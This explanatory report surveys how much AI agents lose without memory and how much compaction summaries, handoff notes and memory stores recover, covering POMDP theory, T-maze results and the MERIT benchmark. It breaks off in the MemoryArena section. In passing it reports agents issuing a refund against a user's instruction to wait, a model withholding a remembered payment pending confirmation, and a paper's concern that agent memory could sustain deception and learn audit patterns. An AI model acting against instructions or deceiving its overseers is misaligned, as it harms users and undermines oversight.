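# How much worse AI agents perform without memory, and how much summaries and handoff notes recover

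## What it means for an agent to have no memory, and how the gap is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by using tools over many steps. It may search the web, run code, edit files or play a game. The result of each action returns as text, and the model then chooses the next action. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

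The model inside an agent keeps nothing from one step to the next. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and ordinary use does not change them. Given a text x, the model computes a probability p(y | x) for each possible continuation y. Every call starts from scratch, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, and the model has only its training and x to work from. An agent appears to remember what it did a minute ago because the software around the model includes the history of the run in x at each step.

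Engineers call that software the *harness*. It supplies the tools, carries out the actions the model requests, manages the text the model receives and saves files. Its main difficulty is that x has a maximum length, called the *context window* and measured in tokens (pieces of text of about four characters each). The *Hitchhiker's Guide* compares a window of 128,000 tokens with a typical book of about 670,000. Some recent models have windows of a million tokens, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average run on two of its benchmarks takes several hundred thousand tokens. Performance also tends to fall before the window is full. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

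On a long enough job, the harness has to drop something from the context window. The usual method is *compaction*, which replaces the interaction history with a shorter summary so that the same task can continue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its own history and then continues in a new context that holds the summary and the five most recently accessed files. Most harnesses compact the history when the window is about 90 to 95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. In a *context reset*, the harness clears the window partway through a task and the agent continues from an empty one, normally with the task instructions put back in.

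By default, an agent keeps nothing from one session to the next. A *session* is one continuous run that starts from an empty interaction history, and a run is *memoryless* if nothing the agent learned in earlier sessions is available to it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build and test agents, in which the agent receives a task, reasons, calls tools, delivers its answer and resets. *Episodic operation* means working only in such bounded sessions, with a harness that discards the agent's internal state at the end of each. Ding and colleagues point out that this is convenient for safety, since a designer who has checked one episode does not have to worry about the influence of earlier ones.

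How much worse agents perform without memory matters for policy as well as engineering, because some researchers have proposed limits on what AI systems may carry over. *Enforced Amnesia as a Way to Mitigate the Potential Risk* (Tkachenko, 2024) proposes regularly resetting an AI system's memory, or blocking access to it, to reduce the suffering that past memories might cause if the system were conscious. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) argues that agents able to recall their own past could sustain more elaborate deceptions, retain information that users want gone, and learn the patterns of safety audits. DeChant also saw uses for such memories in monitoring, and recommended that users be able to read and delete them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest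 default. Such limits would reduce performance less if a short note that a person can read makes up for the missing memory.

### Levels of carried state

Most of the cases researchers have tested fall into five levels of memory loss, which differ in what information the agent has when it resumes work.

| Level | What the agent has when it resumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing survives | The task instructions and an untouched environment | Each problem gets its own session and a clean copy of the files |
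| Environment state survives | The instructions, plus whatever earlier work changed in the world | A half-finished program on disk, with no record of how it came about |
| A summary or note survives | The same, plus a short text about the earlier work | A compaction summary, or a progress file |
| The full transcript survives | A complete record of the earlier work, in context or in a searchable store | A log of every message and tool result |
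| The weights change | A model that has itself absorbed the earlier work | Further training on the agent's past runs |

*Environment state* is what the agent's work has changed in the world, such as files and code, and it survives a reset without anyone having to save it. How much it helps depends on the kind of work. A coding agent that loses its history still has the half-written program, but a search agent that has spent an hour reading web pages has changed nothing on the web that would help it resume.

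In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the first three levels on the same tasks. They took successful runs on software-engineering problems, stopped them partway, and had an agent continue from different starting points. When they stopped the runs three quarters of the way through, an agent with no history finished 15.6% of tasks from the original repository and 71.9% from the repository as the earlier work had left it. Adding a summary about a tenth the length of the history raised this to 86.1%, averaged over twelve models that wrote the summaries. Most of the improvement from 15.6% to 86.1% came from the files alone.

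A *handoff note* is a text or file that an agent writes in one session for use in the next. It resembles a compaction summary and sits at the same level, but the agent usually writes it as part of its work, whereas compaction happens when the context window runs out. Anthropic's guide calls this structured note-taking. In its example, Claude kept tallies of its training, maps of explored regions and notes on combat while playing Pokémon, and reread them after each context reset.

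*External memory* is a store outside the model that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions. It can be a single text file or a database with its own search system. In *Agent Memory*, Omri, Gan and colleagues (2026) sort ten such systems by how they build and search the store. Some cut the raw history into chunks and index them. Mem0 instead uses a language model to rewrite conversations into short facts, then adds, updates or deletes entries as new facts come in. An external memory therefore belongs with either the notes or the full transcript, depending on how much of the original history it keeps.

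A complete transcript can fall well short of perfect memory. If the harness keeps it in the context window, every step becomes longer and more expensive, and context rot sets in. If the harness keeps it on disk, the agent has to look up what it needs. Salle and colleagues tried the second approach, writing the whole message history to a file before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, uses the term "functional forgetting" for a related problem, in which a record is still in the store but has dropped so far in the search rankings that the agent never sees it.

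Changing the weights is the most thorough way to carry experience over, because the model then needs no retrieval step, but it is also the hardest to control. The same survey notes that updates can damage unrelated abilities, and that a memory is much harder to find or delete once training has spread it across the weights. Agents generally run on fixed weights, so researchers mostly compare the other four levels.

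### What different studies mean by "memoryless"

Much of the disagreement about how important memory is comes from researchers using "memoryless", "stateless" and "no memory" for different conditions, and comparing those conditions with different alternatives.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines a stateless system as one that responds to each problem without access to earlier problems or their outcomes, which is close to a full wipe. *CompAct-Bench* has two conditions without any history, one with the earlier files and one without, and their results differ by 56 percentage points at the latest stopping point. Either result could, in a sense, be called "performance without memory".

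Salle and colleagues vary when compaction happens and what form it takes, but they never wipe the agent's memory, and its files stay on disk throughout. For the two models with million-token windows whose results were informative, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moving the trigger anywhere between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no measurable difference to task scores. At both ends of that range, the agent kept its files and either had a summary or finished before it needed one, so the result isn't evidence that memory hardly matters.

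A memory system adds text to the prompt, and that text may affect performance for reasons unrelated to remembering. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes an experiment that checked for this. Every task began in a fresh session, and information could pass between tasks only through "insight cards", summaries that agents had written about earlier experiments. One group received cards from earlier tasks in the same series, a second received cards from an unrelated series, and a third received none. For two of the models, Sonnet and GPT-5.4, the relevant and irrelevant cards gave similar final gains over no cards. Without the group that received unrelated cards, the whole gain would have looked like a benefit of remembered findings.

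Removing memory also means different things depending on where the memory is. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* points out that researchers can stop an agent from writing to an external store, stop it from reading, or empty the store, and that these test different things. It also points out that when an agent has conversation history, tool state and a database, an experiment may show that it does better than a memoryless agent without showing which of the three was responsible.

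### Memory gain and recovery share

The basic measure is a subtraction:

memory gain = score with carried state − score of the same system on the same task without it

The gain metric in *Continual Learning Bench* has this form, and so does the difference between "stateful" and "reset" performance that the survey recommends. Researchers sometimes relax the requirement that the comparison use the same system. For each model and series of tasks, *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) averages five memoryless runs in one common configuration and subtracts that average from every learning method's score. This saves a lot of computation and gives all the methods one reference point. But if a method comes with better instructions or extra model calls that would help even an agent without memory, the benefit counts as memory gain.

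Memory gain alone cannot show how good a summary is, because that depends on how much there was to lose. For this the useful quantity is the share of the loss that the summary or note wins back:

recovery share = (score with note − score after wipe) / (score uninterrupted − score after wipe)

In an invented example, an agent scores 80 when it works through a task without interruption, 40 when the harness wipes its context halfway and leaves it nothing, and 70 when it resumes from a handoff note after the wipe. The wipe lowers the score by 40 points and the note recovers 30 of them, so the recovery share is 30/40, or 75%.

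The recovery share means little without the size of the loss. Suppose instead (again with invented numbers) that the agent scored 80 uninterrupted, 78 after a wipe and 79.5 with a note. The recovery share would still be 75%, but the wipe would have lowered the score by only two points. On a test of 200 pass-or-fail tasks, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost three points, so a share of a two-point loss would be mostly noise. The share can also fall below 0 or above 100%. A misleading note can leave an agent worse off than a clean wipe, and an agent with a good note can outscore the uninterrupted run if the full history had grown long enough to hurt performance. For the longest tasks, the history does not fit in any context window, so no uninterrupted run is possible and the share cannot be calculated.

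The recovery share also depends on what counts as a wipe. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three, so the uninterrupted score is 100% by construction. Based on their figures for the latest stopping point, the summary's recovery share is 84% if a wipe means going back to the original repository, and 51% if it means keeping the files and losing the history. The 51% figure is a better measure of the summary itself, though the 84% figure may be closer to what a manager wants to know when deciding whether to let an agent's work carry over at all.

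Some researchers divide the gain by something else, the room left for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with carried state − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that goes from 40 to 70 out of 100 gains 30 points, and one that goes from 90 to 95 gains 5, but each has closed half of the distance to a perfect score. Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by that distance so that gains on tasks where the memoryless system already does well still show up in the average. This also lets them combine tasks with different units, such as forecasting accuracy and profit. The ratio is unstable when the score without memory is close to perfect. A system that scores 98 without memory and 97 with it, perhaps by luck, receives a normalised gain of −50%. This ratio and the recovery share are easy to confuse. In the first invented example, the note's normalised gain is 30/60, or 50%,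 because the gain is measured against a perfect score of 100, not the 80 that the agent reaches uninterrupted.

### What can distort the gap

Even when the definitions are fixed, the measured gap depends on the tasks chosen, the step budget and how much each condition was tuned.

I expect the choice of tasks to affect the measured gap most, because a researcher can pick tasks that make memory essential or nearly useless. *Continual Learning Bench* includes only tasks whose problems share a hidden structure that a system can discover by working on them. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure column names, and it earns more reward the fewer exploratory queries it needs. An agent that starts afresh each time has to work out the column names again for every question. Such a test measures how well a system uses experience when experience is valuable, but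 not how often that happens in ordinary work. Salle and colleagues see the opposite bias in most current benchmarks, where the goal never changes, no user adds instructions along the way, and progress stays on disk. An agent can then rebuild most of what compaction removes by reading its own files.

Selecting tasks by past success can make compaction look more harmful than it is. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks the agent had solved in three out of three attempts, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance failures for damage from compaction. But a task the agent solves 80% of the time has about a one in two chance of passing this filter, and the agent would still fail a fourth attempt one time in five with its memory intact. Part of the drop from 100% is therefore likely to be ordinary variation.

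The step budget determines whether an agent can make up for what it has lost. In *CompAct-Bench*, if the original run took 20 actions and the interruption comes after 15, the agent that resumes gets at most 5 more. Chen and colleagues set this limit so that extra work could not hide missing information. The test is strict because the agent has to match a run that went well, and one forgotten fact that takes three steps to find again can make it fail. With a generous budget, many of these failures would presumably become successes that take more steps. Both results are informative, but a study that reports only success rates will show a large penalty under the strict budget and a small one under the generous budget.

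It is harder for outsiders to see how a memory system was tuned. Omri and colleagues concede that an exact like-for-like comparison of memory systems is impossible, and they had to adjust several of them, for instance by rewriting Mem0's instructions for some datasets and capping the number of memory operations Letta could make. Settings that suit one model may not suit another. When Salle and colleagues deleted the model's earlier reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex showed no such drop. They used only three papers and two runs per setting, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

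The memoryless condition also needs tuning, which is easy to neglect. If a researcher builds a harness around notes and then switches the notes off, the agent may still have instructions that refer to them. Someone designing a harness for memoryless work would instead tell the agent to inspect the files and run the tests first. To address this, the survey recommends adding more baselines, including an agent with the full history in context, one with a fixed reference collection to search, and one with the same amount of computation but no accumulated experience.

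## What theory predicts about agents that cannot remember

Decades before anyone built agents from language models, researchers in operations research and AI worked out how much worse an ideal agent performs when it forgets. Their standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see what state the world is in. At each step the agent takes an action, which earns a reward and may change the state, and then receives an observation that carries some information about the new state. A coding agent is in much the same position. The state includes every file in the repository, how the program really behaves and what the user wants, while an observation is the output of a single command.

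Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a POMDP by six components:

- S, the set of states
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′

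The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the past is useful to the agent only for working out the current state.

### Belief states

Since the agent cannot see the state, the best it can do is assign a probability to each possibility. Kaelbling and colleagues call this set of probabilities, b(s), the *belief state*. After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates it by the ordinary rules of probability:

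b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the chance of arriving in s′ given where the agent might have been, and O adjusts that chance for what the agent then saw. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their example has four cells in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. The agent can move east or west, but one time in ten it slips and goes the opposite way. Suppose it is equally likely to start in any of the three identical cells, moves east and does not find the goal. Its belief state, from the first cell to the fourth, is now [0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45]. After a second unsuccessful move east it is [0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74]. Every cell the agent has seen looked the same, but moving west now has about a 68% chance of reaching the goal, compared with about 22% for moving east again.

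The belief state is a *sufficient statistic* for the history. If the agent computes it correctly, the full record of earlier actions and observations adds no information about the current state, and a policy based on the belief state alone can be optimal. Kaelbling and colleagues credit this in part to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965).

In principle, then, an agent can replace a long transcript with a summary and perform just as well. But to compute the belief state, the agent needs a correct model of the world (T and O). The belief state also contains one number for every possible state, and a software repository has an enormous number of possible states. For some problems, no memory of fixed size is enough. Kaelbling and colleagues note that even in some problems with only two states, an agent that runs indefinitely has to keep a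 count to act optimally.

### How much a memoryless policy can lose

A *memoryless policy* chooses each action from the latest observation alone. An agent in a memoryless run still remembers the current session, so the results below describe a more extreme case.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, constructed a problem with two states that look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states. The last column gives the totals for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

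| Policy | Total discounted reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and always picks the paying action | R/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| Alternates between the two actions (worst case) | −R + γR/(1 − γ) | 8 |
| Picks either action at random, half the time each | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the same action (best case) | R − γR/(1 − γ) | −8 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as R grows. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100 the loss has a ceiling, so in practice the result means there is no general guarantee that forgetting a little causes only a small drop in score. This is a worst case, and *Learning Policies with External Memory* points out that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems.

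Random choice beats any fixed choice here because a fixed choice gets stuck. The same thing happens in the row of four cells. An agent that always moves east from a blank cell does well from the first two cells, but from the fourth it keeps walking into the wall until a slip carries it back to the goal, which takes ten attempts on average. A language-model agent that keeps losing the record of a failed command, and so keeps repeating it, gets stuck in a similar way. Alternating does much better than random choice and requires the agent to remember only one bit, its last action.

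Finding the best memoryless policy is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) reports that Littman showed in 1994 that it is NP-complete to decide whether any deterministic memoryless policy reaches a given target. Every known exact method for NP-complete problems can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The 2011 paper proves that the search remains NP-hard when the policy may choose at random, even for an agent that ignores its observations and draws every action from the same fixed probabilities. Finding the best policy with unrestricted memory is harder still, and *My Brain is Full* (2013) describes it as PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps and uncomputable over an infinite number.

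Nobody knows how well the best possible agent without memory would do on a realistic task, even if researchers carefully tune the memoryless condition in their experiments.

### The T-maze

The T-maze is about the simplest task in which forgetting hurts performance. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits it to Bakker (2001). An agent starts at one end of a corridor and sees a cue, "left" or "right", each equally likely. It then walks past L identical cells to a junction, where it has to turn the way the cue indicated. In the version in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024), a correct turn earns 1 and a wrong turn earns 0.

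At the junction, a memoryless agent sees the same thing whichever cue appeared. If it turns left with probability p, its chance of being right is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, so randomising doesn't help. An agent that stores one bit is always right, so the memory gain is 50 percentage points.

If one of k equally likely cues indicates which of k exits is correct, an agent with no memory chooses correctly 1/k of the time, and remembering the cue perfectly takes log₂ k bits. A shorter note of b bits can distinguish only 2ᵇ cases, so the agent is right at most 2ᵇ/k of the time. With eight exits, the best possible accuracy is 12.5% with no note, 25% with one bit, 50% with two and 100% with three. Notes that are too short therefore recover disproportionately little of the lost accuracy. In this example, one bit is a third of the information needed but recovers only a seventh of the loss.

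*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) tested the log₂ k prediction on learned memories. Every memory that solved the maze carried at least the predicted number of bits down the corridor and none after the junction. Most carried exactly that number, but several carried an extra 0.1 to 0.5 bits. The prediction is the same for every corridor length tested, from 5 to 80 cells, because a longer walk adds nothing the agent needs to know.

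Now suppose the agent can draw on the walls. If the cue is "left", it starts a chalk line on the left wall. In each cell it sees the line and extends it, and at the junction it turns to the side with the line. The agent still has no internal memory, but it always turns the correct way. *Learning Policies with External Memory* develops this into a general method, in which an agent without internal memory learns to change its surroundings so that it can choose its actions from what it sees, as people do with shopping lists.

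Designers of memory tests have had trouble keeping agents from using the environment as memory. In one T-maze variant in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), they had to stop the player from using its own position to record the cue. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a video-game task where the agent must collect objects that match the colour of a column. An agent without memory learned to keep the column in sight at all times, even in a room full of walls that blocked the view from many angles.

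Sometimes an agent can go back and look at the cue again. In the maze in *More Than Irrational* (2025), simulated agents with a 40% chance of losing their memory learned to look at the cue more times. Those with a 70% chance learned to go back and check it after forgetting. Agents with no memory guessed without looking.

An agent that forgets once, at the junction, needs 2L steps to go back to the cue and return. If each step carries a penalty of c, going back earns 1 − 2Lc and guessing earns ½, so going back is worthwhile only if L is less than 1/(4c). With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the corridor must be shorter than 25 cells. If there is a step limit, an agent with fewer than 2L steps left has to guess.

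Remembering outdated information doesn't help either. In the Endless T-maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent walks through a chain of mazes, each with a new cue that makes the previous one invalid. It never needs to remember more than one bit at a time, but it has to overwrite that bit at every new cue. If the cues are independent, an agent that keeps using an old one is right half the time, the same as an agent with no memory.

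### Where the needed information is

Based on these cases, forgetting should hurt a language-model agent more when its history is the only source for more of the information it still needs. For information the agent can rebuild from its environment, the penalty should depend on how many steps rebuilding takes.

An agent that loses its memory halfway through a programming job can reread its code in a few steps, but it may need several searches to find a web page it consulted. It can rediscover that an approach does not work by trying it again, which could take as much work as the first attempt. But if the user mentioned once, in conversation, that an old file format must keep working, that instruction may exist nowhere else, in which case the agent can recover it only by asking.

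In theory, a reset should lower performance least when progress is stored in files and the step budget is generous, and most when the task depends on information the agent was told or discovered but did not write down. In *CompAct-Bench*, files alone restored a large share of success, which fits this prediction. Handoff notes should help most when they record information missing from the environment.

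### Limits on what a summary can hold

Unlike the agent in the T-maze, an agent whose context window is full usually does not know in advance which fact it will need. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked in *Context Compaction Theory* how long a summary has to be in that case.

Compaction can be modeled as a game. The history is a set of items, such as error messages and design decisions. A *condenser* turns the items into a message of at most B bits. A question then arrives, and an *interpreter* has to answer it from the message alone. In a coding agent such as Claude Code, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

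Their main theorem is that the smallest B that keeps the error at or below some level ε equals the *one-way communication complexity*, a quantity from computer science. In that setting, Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice does not know the question and can send Bob only one message. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with error at most ε. The proof is short because the two problems have the same structure, with Alice as the condenser and Bob as the interpreter. The theorem is useful because existing results about messages now apply to summaries.

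In one of their examples, an agent scans a repository and records the N outside packages it depends on. Later the user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. That list could name any package, so the summary has to preserve the exact set of dependencies. This takes at least N log₂(|U|/N) bits, where U is the set of all possible packages. For 500 dependencies with 64-bit names, the bound is about 27,500 bits, and storing the names takes 32,000, so a summary can save little space over copying them. The names take up only about 4 kilobytes, though, so the bound becomes a real obstacle only for much larger collections.

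Tirmazi and colleagues also compare two ways of compacting. *Selection* keeps some of the original items and drops the rest, as some tools do by deleting the oldest messages. *Generation* writes new text, as a summariser does. They prove that selection can need far more space. Suppose there are n possible items, each log₂ n bits long, and the task is to record which of them occurred. Generation can do this with n bits, one yes or no per item. Selection without error needs n log₂ n bits, because each possible history must leave a different set of kept items, which happens only if selection keeps everything. With 1,024 possible items, generation needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240.

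The theorems have assumptions that limit how far they apply:

- They cover a single compaction. Repeated compaction cannot bring back what an earlier one discarded, so the minimum still holds, but how errors grow over a series of compactions is an open problem.
- The question cannot depend on the contents of the summary. An adversary who reads the summary and asks about whatever is missing falls outside the theorem.
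- They count bits and ignore computation. No model can beat a lower bound, but an upper bound shows only that some procedure would work, and a language model may be unable to carry it out.
- The interpreter has nothing but the summary. A real agent could reopen the repository's own list of dependencies, so the bounds apply most directly to information that exists only in the history.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a deployed system comes to the optimum. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise the conversation. According to the instructions, the only later questions would be whether a given address was in the set. Each of three runs had 200 questions, half of them about addresses in the set. The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, the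 error rate was 2%.

The summaries described the collection in general terms, mentioning, for example, that it contained many phishing addresses. They were only about 14,000 bits long, less than one bit per address. By the paper's bound, even a perfect encoding of that length would give the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this kind of question, would err about a third of the time. So the model wrote too little and used the space badly. As Tirmazi and colleagues acknowledge, the test covered one service at one time, on one unusual task. Few users need an agent to recall thousands of arbitrary strings, and those who do could have it save them to a file.

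### Why theory cannot give the size of the penalty

None of this gives the size of the penalty for a real task. To calculate it, a researcher would need the states, the probabilities in T and O, and the rewards, which nobody can write down for a software repository or a week of office work.

The penalty also depends on how well the agent can guess what it has forgotten. In the T-maze, if the cue is "left" 90% of the time, a memoryless agent that always turns left is correct 90% of the time, and the gain from memory shrinks from 50 percentage points to 10. Language models learn a great deal of general knowledge in training, so they may assume many of the facts in a lost history anyway. The number of such facts has to be measured, and it presumably changes with each generation of models.

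The theory also assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of its information. Extra memory can never lower such an agent's expected score, because the agent can ignore anything unhelpful. Language models don't always use information this well, because they suffer from context rot and irrelevant text can mislead them. So when an experiment finds that memory lowers the score by more than chance would explain, the cause is how the model or the memory system handled the information.

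## Experiments in which later tasks depend on facts from earlier ones

In theory, forgetting hurts most when an agent's history is the only source of something it still needs. Several research groups have built tests of this condition, in which an agent learns a fact in one session and later gets a task it cannot do properly without that fact. The tests work like the T-maze, with a language model in place of the simple agent.

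Here too, the score without memory depends on how easily the agent can guess. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a test in which a robot has to remember which closed drawer holds an object. Without memory, it picks the right drawer 53% of the time and completes 39% of the tasks. With full memory, it always picks the right drawer and completes 74% of the tasks, failing the rest because of errors in its movements. If the missing fact is an exact sum of money, guessing almost never works and the score without memory is zero. The test's designer determines this minimum score by choosing which fact the agent must remember, so a score of zero isn't evidence of how well agents perform.

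### MERIT

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) introduced MERIT, a benchmark in which agents use tools to do customer support, IT operations and personal-assistant tasks. Sessions come in groups of four to six that share the same customers or systems. In one customer-support group, for example, the user and the agent agree on a partial refund, and the user tells the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session the agent has to issue the refund, but nothing in that session states the amount. A program checks whether the agent made the right change to the database.

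The fact must reach the later session only through memory. An automated check confirms that the value appears neither in the later session's inputs nor in the initial database. In early trials, some agents issued the refund immediately, despite being told to wait. The later session then counted as a success even if the agent remembered nothing, because the money had already gone out. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the agent makes the required change during the later session.

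In the pilot, agents without memory completed none of the dependent tasks, in any domain or at any level of difficulty. They completed 83 to 100% of the tasks that needed no earlier fact, so they could use the tools and lacked only the information. On the easiest dependent tasks, which need a single fact, every type of memory raised the success rate to between 55 and 100%.

These gains apply only to tasks that depend on earlier facts. If a share q of an agent's work is of this kind, and memory neither helps nor hurts the rest, then

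overall gain = q × gain on dependent tasks

Mishra and Mishra set q to 50%, which gives an overall gain of about 28 to 50 percentage points. If q were 5%, the same memory systems would add only 3 to 5 points. Like Continual Learning Bench, the experiment doesn't measure how large q is in real work.

### Facts that change

At MERIT's hardest level, the user revises the fact in a later session, and the agent has to act on the latest version. Mishra and Mishra compared several kinds of memory here:

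- *Full replay* puts the transcripts of all earlier sessions into the context.
- *Embedding retrieval* converts pieces of past text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and fetches the pieces closest to the current request.
- *Summarisation* has a language model rewrite a running summary after each session.
- A *fact store* has a language model extract facts into a table, where a new value overwrites the old one.

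They registered their hypotheses and statistical methods in advance and ran three models, using three random seeds for GPT-4.1 mini and one each for GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Including the pilot, they scored 23,440 sessions at a total cost of $42.57. The table gives success rates on tasks that depend on a revised fact.

| Memory | Domain | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
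| Embedding retrieval | Customer support | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| | IT operations | 95% | 45% | 38% |
| | Personal assistant | 30% | 60% | 37% |
| Summarisation | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| | IT operations | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| | Personal assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fact store | Customer support | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| | IT operations | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| | Personal assistant | 70% | 90% | 90% |

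All three models scored 100% with full replay and 0 to 5% with no memory, so each figure in the table is close to the share of the lost performance that the method recovered. Summaries recovered 80 to 100% of the loss, fact stores 70 to 100%, and embedding retrieval 30 to 95%. With embedding retrieval, GPT-4.1 mini scored 45%, 90% or 75% in customer support, depending on the seed.

Mishra and Mishra's explanation is that retrieval returns the old and new values together, without showing which is current. A summary that a model rewrites after each session tends to keep only the latest value. Combining the fact store with retrieval did worse than the fact store alone in all three domains of the pilot, because retrieval brought the outdated values back.

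Scores for summaries depended on how the summaries were made. In the pilot, Mishra and Mishra first made them by cutting the text short, and these scored 0%, 15% and 0% on revised facts in the three domains. Summaries written by a language model scored 100%, 70% and 100% on the same tasks. The extraction method also affected results for fact stores. On IT tasks that needed several facts, replacing hand-written extraction rules with a language model lowered the success rate from 100% to 40%.

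MERIT is an easy test for a summary in that each group has only a handful of short sessions and a few facts, so there is little to leave out. The limits that Tirmazi and colleagues derived apply when a history contains more facts than the summary can hold, which doesn't happen here. MERIT's users also follow scripts, and it has only ten groups of sessions for each combination of domain and difficulty. A check on the newer Claude Sonnet 5, in customer support only, gave a similar ranking, with 75% for embedding retrieval and 100% for both summaries and the fact store.

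### Recalling a fact and acting on it

An agent can have the right fact in its context and still not use it. In the pilot, embedding retrieval returned the latest value in 55 of the sessions that needed a revised fact, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them and failed to use it in the other 25. The success rates suggest that 60 sessions needed a revised fact, which would mean retrieval missed the value in only five.

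It is useful to split the success rate into two parts:

success rate = share of tasks where the fact reaches the context × share of those where the agent acts on it correctly

For these sessions that is 55/60 × 30/55, or 50%. A test of recall alone would give the memory system about 92%.

The transcripts show two common failures. When old and new values appear together, the agent may choose the old one, average them or ask the user. When a task needs several facts, the agent may use only the ones closest to the wording of the request. Even with the full transcript in context, agents ignored the facts half the time in one set of such tasks. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because Mishra and Mishra used a program that looks for the exact value in the agent's tool calls. When a person checked 100 sessions, the program had missed seven in which the agent did use the value.

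An agent may remember a fact and still sensibly decide not to act on it. With the full transcript in its context, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% of the customer-support tasks with revised facts. It stated the refund amount it remembered but declined to pay it, on the grounds that the only evidence for the new amount was its own messages repeating what the user had said. It requested a supervisor's confirmation instead. A company might well prefer this, but MERIT counts it as a failure. Comparing each model with its own full-replay score, as Mishra and Mishra recommend, separates this caution from a failure of memory.

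The problem also occurs within a single long task. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes facts that an agent learns from the user, tools or written policies but that "later stop influencing the agent's decisions". It proposes a second agent that watches the first one work and inserts a reminder when an old fact becomes relevant.

### What memory costs

Mishra and Mishra also recorded the cost of every memory operation, including the model calls that write summaries and extract facts. They measured value for money as

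gain per dollar = (success rate with memory − success rate without) / (cost per session with memory − cost without)

For the easiest customer-support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory, $0.00066 with a fact store, $0.00095 with summaries and $0.00126 with full replay. The fact store had the highest gain in success rate per dollar in customer support (4,839) and personal assistance (3,245), where a gain of 1 means going from 0% to 100% success. Embedding retrieval had the highest in IT operations (6,629). Full replay gained 1,222 to 1,741 per dollar, so the best alternative in each domain gained 2.7 to 3.9 times as much per dollar.

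Full replay added only $0.0008 to a customer-support session. At this scale reliability matters far more than price, and full replay was the most reliable option for revised facts. But its cost grows quickly with the length of the history, because each new session includes all the earlier ones. An agent rereads 10 sessions' worth of text over 5 sessions of equal length, and 1,225 sessions' worth over 50.

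### MemoryArena

MERIT's dependent tasks are simple once the agent has the right fact. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, built a much harder test called MemoryArena. It has 701 tasks, each a chain of about seven subtasks on average, with a separate session for each subtask. There are four environments:

- *Bundled shopping*: the agent buys six products, one per session, and each has to be compatible with the earlier purchases.
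- *Group travel*: the agent plans a trip for one traveller after another, with requests such as a hotel rated at least two levels above Rebecca's.
- *Progressive search*: the agent looks for an answer on the web while each session adds another condition.
- *Formal reasoning*: the agent works through a chain of results from a research paper in mathematics or physics, where later steps use earlier ones.

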